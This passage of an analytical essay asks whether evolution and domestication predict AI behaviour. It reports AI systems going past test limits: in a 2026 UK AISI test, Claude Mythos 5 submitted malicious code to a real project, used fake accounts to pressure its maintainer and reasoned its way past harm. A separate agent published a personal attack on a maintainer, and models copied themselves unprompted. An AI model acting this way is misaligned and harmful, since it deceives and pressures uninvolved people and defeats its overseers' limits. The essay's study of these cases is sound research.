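Computer experiments give this prediction some support from outside biology. In Tierra, a digital world that Boudry describes, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing between them. Some evolved into parasites, and others into parasites of those parasites. Arms races and forms of deception also emerged. The programs don't descend from living things, although people designed the world they evolved in. The experiment suggests that blind selection can produce exploitation without animal ancestry or much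 intelligence.

Newer systems combine copying with more capable AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model to modify coding agents and then tests their descendants. Müller and colleagues think such methods are bringing AI closer to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry objects that the process is breeding, because people still set the coding tests that determine which agents produce descendants.

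*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation, and that selection improves its ability to copy itself. The models still depend on a controlled environment to run and train them, much as a virus depends on a host cell. Most mutations are fatal, and a lineage stops evolving once it copies itself perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that modern AI can meet the basic conditions for evolution, but not that such a lineage would last outside the laboratory.

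In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions and breaking into computers to do so. They say this behavior could make uncontrolled evolution possible, though it did not itself result from evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, adds that AI could pass on improvements it had acquired and design new ones, so it wouldn't have to wait for useful mutations.

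Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He accepts his critics' comparison with antibiotics, in which every incomplete attempt at eradication favours the strains best able to survive it. But he thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Our own ancestors' effect on large mammals is the obvious exception, but he replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, while people would have AI on their side. This reply depends on the domesticated systems being capable and loyal enough, which is part of the dispute.

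Despite these differences, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. But he objects to his critics' broader appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against severe harm before they are certain it will happen. He argues that delaying a useful technology can also cause deaths.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would shape very intelligent systems for long if those systems escaped human control. They think such systems would plan their own development. That would make their evolution less Darwinian, but not necessarily safer for people. Dogs became friendly because breeders wanted friendly dogs, and machines that chose their own successors might not select for friendliness.

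### Choosing a class by its causes

Smoking damages the marathon runner's lungs and running strengthens her heart, and each effect occurs with or without the other. If doctors know how large these effects are and how they interact, the insurer can estimate her risk without records of people exactly like her. We can choose classes for AI in the same way, by asking what causes the behaviour in the known cases and whether that cause is present in the new one.

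| Class | Cause of the behaviour in known cases | Is the cause present in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A more intelligent species | One party's knowledge, technology and cooperation give it power that the other can't resist | It depends on what AI systems can do, what people let them control, and whether people can still stop them |
| A domesticated animal | People decide which individuals reproduce, and can recognise the traits they want | Mostly, but tests can miss hidden traits and rare failures |
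| A tool | It acts only when someone uses it | Yes for a system that answers one question and stops, less so for an agent working alone on a long task |
| A freely evolving replicator | Variants copy themselves and compete without anyone choosing between them | Yes in experiments such as Tierra; elsewhere, only if systems keep copying themselves and varying outside human control |

Why an AI system behaves like a tool matters more than whether we call it one. Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects even a superintelligent system to "sit there waiting for some input". He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that one AI service may consist of dozens of models that each do a brief task, with no lasting agent behind them. Both descriptions fit some systems well, but they reflect how people built those systems, not a limit on intelligence. They would not apply to a lasting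 agent built with an open-ended task.

An AI system can belong to several classes at once. It may be selected for obedience, used as a tool, and more intelligent than the people who use it. There is no record of that combination, because every animal people have domesticated was less intelligent than its breeders. Dogs are evidence that selection can produce obedience, and gorillas that a less intelligent species can lose control to a more intelligent one. Neither case shows which effect would be stronger in a system that was both selected for obedience and more intelligent than people.

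Extraterrestrials are easier to classify than AI systems because natural selection presumably shaped them or their makers. But selection could have made them cooperative as well as power-seeking.

For AI, the most useful fact to track is who controls copying. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep that control at first, by deciding which systems receive computing power. But control could weaken gradually. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the line between breeding and uncontrolled evolution will be hard to enforce unless regulators can measure it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of both the model's abilities and the whole system around it.

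## Human evolution as evidence about trained AI, and AI behaviour as a new case

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many children as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat this as a warning about AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can train a machine to behave well and still end up with one that has goals they didn't intend. The argument uses humans as an example of what selection does to minds, so it doesn't depend on AI inheriting anything from apes.

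### Sweeteners and contraception

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book uses an analogy to evolution, under the heading "You Don't Get What You Train For", to challenge the intuitive expectation that developers will get friendly AI if they keep selecting systems that respond in a friendly way. Soares gave a short version of the analogy on the Clearer Thinking podcast. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily. After people invented fast food and Oreos, the same taste began to lead them to eat unhealthily, and the small gap between what they liked and what was good for them became large.

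Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. To see why selection left us with a taste for sweetness that sucralose can satisfy, suppose that 98% of the sweet things our ancestors found were nourishing (the number is invented). An animal that ate whatever tasted sweet would get 98 useful meals from 100 attempts. An animal that wanted energy itself, and could work out which foods contained it, would get at most 100. If the extra thinking used more energy than two meals provided, the simpler animal would do better. Selection would then favour a liking for sweetness, and the difference between liking sweetness and wanting energy would hardly matter until someone invented a sweetener.

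Training could go wrong in the same way, because two goals that produce the same behaviour during training earn the same reward. A system with the goal of helping people and one with the goal of getting high ratings might give identical answers until the second finds an easier way to get high ratings.

Contraception is a more troubling case than sucralose because it doesn't depend on mistaking one thing for another. For most of our history, a desire for sex was enough to produce children. Many people who use contraception know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, and they don't care. A machine might likewise understand exactly what its developers meant and still pursue something else.

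In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) summarises the book's core argument as the claim that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from how it evolved or was trained. He objects that this reasoning is so general that it would also give us a reason to fear our own descendants, who will grow up in conditions unlike ours.

### Genomes and learners

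The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution and AI training work too differently for one to tell us much about the other. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) mainly argues against a related prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly increase while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect this point out that evolution slowly built the human brain, which then produced civilisation in a tiny fraction of the time. They expect training to similarly build something inside the machine that learns much faster than the training process does.

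Pope attributes the human leap to language and teaching, which let people pass on what they knew. When an animal dies, most of what it learned is lost and only its genes remain. If a brain adjusted itself once a second for 16 hours a day over 30 years, it would make about 630 million adjustments, while selection would change the population's genes only once, and slightly. Once people could pass on their knowledge, they stopped losing most of this learning, and progress sped up enormously. AI training has no comparable loss, because the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, changes the network itself after each batch of examples and keeps the changes.

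The difference matters for goals too. Genes build a brain that finds certain things rewarding, such as sweetness, and a person's wants develop as that brain learns, rather than being listed in the genes. Evolution is therefore more like trying out many designs for a learning system, and AI training is more like the learning that happens during one person's life. Pope has also argued that people come to want ice cream by tasting it and finding it rewarding, not by bringing tastes already formed on the savannah into a supermarket.

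Learning within a lifetime is closer to AI training than evolution is, but the comparison still gives some cause for worry, because parents who punish lying sometimes raise skilful liars instead of honest children. It also makes the problem look more manageable, because parents can watch what a child is learning and change what they reward, and developers can do the same with a machine.

Critics of Pope made two main replies. The first was that many other animals also learn from their elders, so the ability to pass on knowledge can't by itself explain why only humans built a civilisation. This is a reason to doubt Pope's claim that we understand the human leap, but it doesn't show that AI will make a similar one. The second was that Pope sets too high a standard. Even if we can fully explain one event in human history, the rest of evolution might still be informative, and a rule that excluded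 every analogy with a different mechanism would exclude nearly all analogies. That is a fair point, but an analogy is less useful when the difference in mechanism affects what we want to predict, as it does here, because what a learner comes to want depends on how it learns.

### What one species can show

Human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, yet many people use contraception to avoid having children. This is a reason to be less sure that training an AI to be friendly must give it friendly goals.

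Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligent machine would almost certainly not share our values, which needs much stronger support. As with aggression, a single case favours "always" over "half the time" by only 2 to 1. Other animals add little evidence, because no crow or octopus has the abstract idea of descendants that it would need to want them as a goal.

The analogy between human evolution and AI training is weakened by our ancestors' ignorance of genes. Selection can favour a desire only if some individuals have it, and nobody could want to spread their genes before people learned about them in the nineteenth century. A language model, by contrast, can already describe what its developers want, so they can reward it for acting accordingly. This helps only if training affects what the model does as well as what it says.

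Breeding, by contrast, can produce the disposition it selects for. Belyaev selected foxes for tameness and got tame foxes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested imagining careful people who breed an intelligent species for friendliness and check the results as they go. He thinks this might keep working until the species far exceeded present human abilities. Nobody has tried it, and a machine that resembled a tame fox in other ways might be much better at hiding its faults. But contraception and tame foxes together are mixed evidence, so they can't support a prediction that training will almost certainly fail.

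A machine with unexpected goals might still be harmless. To conclude that it would probably harm us, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim of instrumental convergence, which human evolution doesn't prove.

Several critics think the analogy is no longer useful. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution has no goals for humans to depart from, and argues that researchers now have much better evidence from AI systems. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a character called Simplicia asks why anyone would declare the problem unsolvable without studying the details of machine learning. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on vague theory, parables and analogies. The company wants to automate work with AI, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the criticism is reasonable. If training tends to produce unwanted goals, we should be able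 to find signs of this in existing systems.

### Are language models a second sample?

Humans have always lacked a second case of advanced intelligence to compare with their own. Language models can now write programs, prove theorems and work for hours on a single task, but they are far from independent of the human case.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, nearly all of it written by people or in imitation of what people wrote. The collection includes business negotiations, apologies, histories of wars, crime novels and stories about murderous robots. When a model threatens someone or offers a fair compromise, it may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

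Developers then train the model to behave as they want. If a chatbot is patient and helpful, this shows mainly that a company wanted it to be. Crows' behaviour evolved by natural selection, without anyone choosing how crows should behave.

Such a sample adds little under the formula for overlapping observations. If the correlation between humans and language models is 0.9, the two together count as 2/1.9, or about 1.05, independent cases. Testing more models doesn't help much, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. If eight models have an average correlation of 0.8 with one another, they count as about 1.2 independent cases. Nobody has measured these correlations, but they are unlikely to be low.

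Researchers can experiment on language models more easily than on animals. They can run the same model a thousand times, change one sentence in its instructions and see how its behaviour changes. This can help separate possible causes of aggressive or cooperative behaviour: the model's intelligence, its imitation of people, and the task it was working on.

### Games between models

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University had language models play economic games. In one, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a shared pool, which the experimenters double and divide equally among the players. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, but everyone ends with 200 if all contribute and with 100 if nobody does.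 An OpenAI model that answered straight away contributed 96% of the time, while a model that reasoned at length before answering contributed 20% of the time.

Keeping the points always earns more in a single round, so the reasoning model may have kept them because it was better at working out how to earn points, rather than because intelligence makes machines selfish. In the repeated games that Proto and colleagues studied, cooperation could earn players more, and those who scored higher on intelligence tests cooperated more. Both results fit the view that intelligence helps a player do what the game rewards.

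Imitation could also explain the difference. Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time, although attempts to replicate that finding have had mixed results. A model that writes out its reasoning before choosing may be imitating a calculating person.

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between models from three companies and standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied how likely a match was to end after each round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this served them very badly, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. All three companies' models were capable and had learned from similar text, so neither intelligence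 nor imitation of people in general easily explains why they behaved differently. The companies' training choices are a more likely cause.

Conflict has also occurred outside games. After a volunteer who helped run a widely used software project rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. Anthropic describes this case in its account of simulations it ran in summer 2026 on models from six developers. Its researchers were looking for harmful behaviour, so the simulations show what models can do under some conditions but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

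### The July 2026 test

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. After failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

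UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), seven models completed 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs a model took actions on the real internet outside the test's limits. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

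Mythos 5 broke the limits in nine of its 43 runs, under unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. Some of the challenges also contained mistakes that put the intended solution off limits. According to Cyber Daily, AISI thought this pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. AISI hadn't told the models not to deceive people, because it had been unclear whether models with safety training needed to be told.

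These conditions help to explain the behaviour but do not make it harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had trained the model to be honest, so this case is better evidence than the sucralose example that training can fail to produce what developers want.

### Replaying the attack

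During the test, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would show little more than a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, a model works partly from a written summary of its work so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some replays they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and in others they asked it about the situation.

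With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%), though with so few replays the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

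Developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can teach a model what they want in words. That advantage is limited if a model can give the right answer when asked and then not act on it, as Mythos 5 did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the instructions weren't evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. But they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model, so they couldn't test this explanation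 directly.

Anthropic had reached a similar view two months earlier in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which blamed this and other incidents on poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Eight models, one hundred scenarios

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often a model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also analysed the reasons models gave for holding back.

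| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the limits, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the limits, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the limits, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the limits, or harmful |
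| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the limits, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate can have causes other than restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason given in its output was that the attack would be difficult. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on its working text, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test.

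UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made these attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave better if it thought that real people were involved, but the attacks still broke its instructions.

### Intelligence, imitation or the task

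Intelligence played some part in these attacks, because a weak model couldn't have carried them out. The attack rate rose from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because more capable models can overcome more practical obstacles.

But Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are as useful a pair as chimpanzees and bonobos. They are versions of one model from one developer, yet the older version tried to deliver malicious code 200 times as often. A difference in intelligence is unlikely to have caused this. Whether the newer version has better values or is better at spotting tests, high ability didn't force it to attack in these scenarios.

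Imitation is harder to rule out. In 2024, an engineer discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Accounts that were probably fake had earlier pressed its overworked maintainer to share control of the project. Many people wrote about the case, so Mythos 5 could have learned the method from what they wrote. Its motivated reasoning could also be imitation, since people often reason this way. But rewarding a model for finishing tasks could produce the same habit without imitation, and the replays can't distinguish between these explanations.

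The task had a large effect. AISI had asked the models to break into a computer network, so the job already involved an attack. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack cut the rate in the replays from 100% to 12%. Most models also behaved worse in the replays, where they took over an attack already under way, than in the 100 scenarios. GPT-5.5, for example, often continued the inherited attack but never tried to deliver malicious code in the scenarios.

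The incident better fits the claim that agents can seek control as a means to an end than the claim that intelligent beings want to dominate. Mythos 5 tried to gain access to other people's systems because this seemed to be a way to capture the flag. Anthropic had already warned in its published assessment that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Nothing in the AISI report suggests that the model wanted rank or enjoyed winning, and it would have had no use for the software project once it had the flag.

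Better experiments could separate the three causes further. Researchers could train several models that differ only in size, to see whether aggression rises with ability. They could train others of equal size on text with most accounts of crime and war removed. They could also give all the models tasks that involve no attack, such as dividing a budget or sharing a limited supply of computing time. But as long as the models learn from human writing, even a perfect experiment would provide evidence only about the intelligence of machines that people taught.

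### Minds without human teachers

Some machines have learned without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned by playing against itself. But people chose these games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so AlphaZero's attempts to win are no evidence of whether intelligent agents prefer to fight.

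Experiments on artificial evolution give the agents more choice. In 2011, Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller published a test of Hamilton's rule on groups of eight simulated robots. Each robot searched for food and could keep the benefit of what it found or share it with the group. The robots' "genes" controlled simple neural networks, and the robots that did best supplied the genes for the next generation. The researchers tried 25 combinations of how related the robots were, how much a robot lost by sharing and how much the others gained. After 500 generations, sharing had become common in the combinations where the rule predicts it.

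Sara Mitri, Floreano and Keller had reported less cooperative behaviour in 2009. Their robots competed for food and gave off light that others could see. At first the robots flashed at random, but because they gathered around the food, the light was brightest there and showed others where to go. Within a few hundred generations, and without being programmed to mislead their rivals, the robots evolved to conceal this information, though never completely.

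These robots didn't evolve from animals and weren't trained on human writing, so their behaviour independently supports the claims that cooperation can spread among relatives and that competition can favour concealment. But the researchers decided how much food there was, who was related to whom and what the robots could do, so the results can't show how common such conditions are elsewhere. The robots were also much too simple to plan or bargain.

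Cleland doubts that artificial life of this kind can solve the N = 1 problem. Its makers have to decide which features of life to build in, and everything they know about life comes from Earth. If they assume that copying, variation and competition are what matter, their artificial organisms will copy themselves, vary and compete. This shows that the assumptions work together, but not that life elsewhere must fit them. The same objection applies to artificial minds, because an engineer who thinks that intelligence means winning will probably build an environment that rewards winning.

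A more independent test would need many separate artificial worlds, with agents that started from almost nothing and never saw human text. Fighting, trading and avoiding others would each have to be a workable way to live in at least some worlds. Researchers would have to avoid selecting agents for how they treated one another. The agents would also have to become intelligent enough to solve many kinds of problem, which no digital organisms have yet done. Researchers could then see whether aggression rose or fell as intelligence increased, and whether the result was the same across worlds.

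Even this would be weaker evidence than it seemed if a single team designed all the worlds. Ten worlds with an average correlation of 0.5 would provide only about as much evidence as 1.8 independent cases. Teams with very different ideas about intelligence would provide better evidence, particularly if some of them expected the others' results to be wrong. But they would all still rely on human ideas about what counts as a mind.
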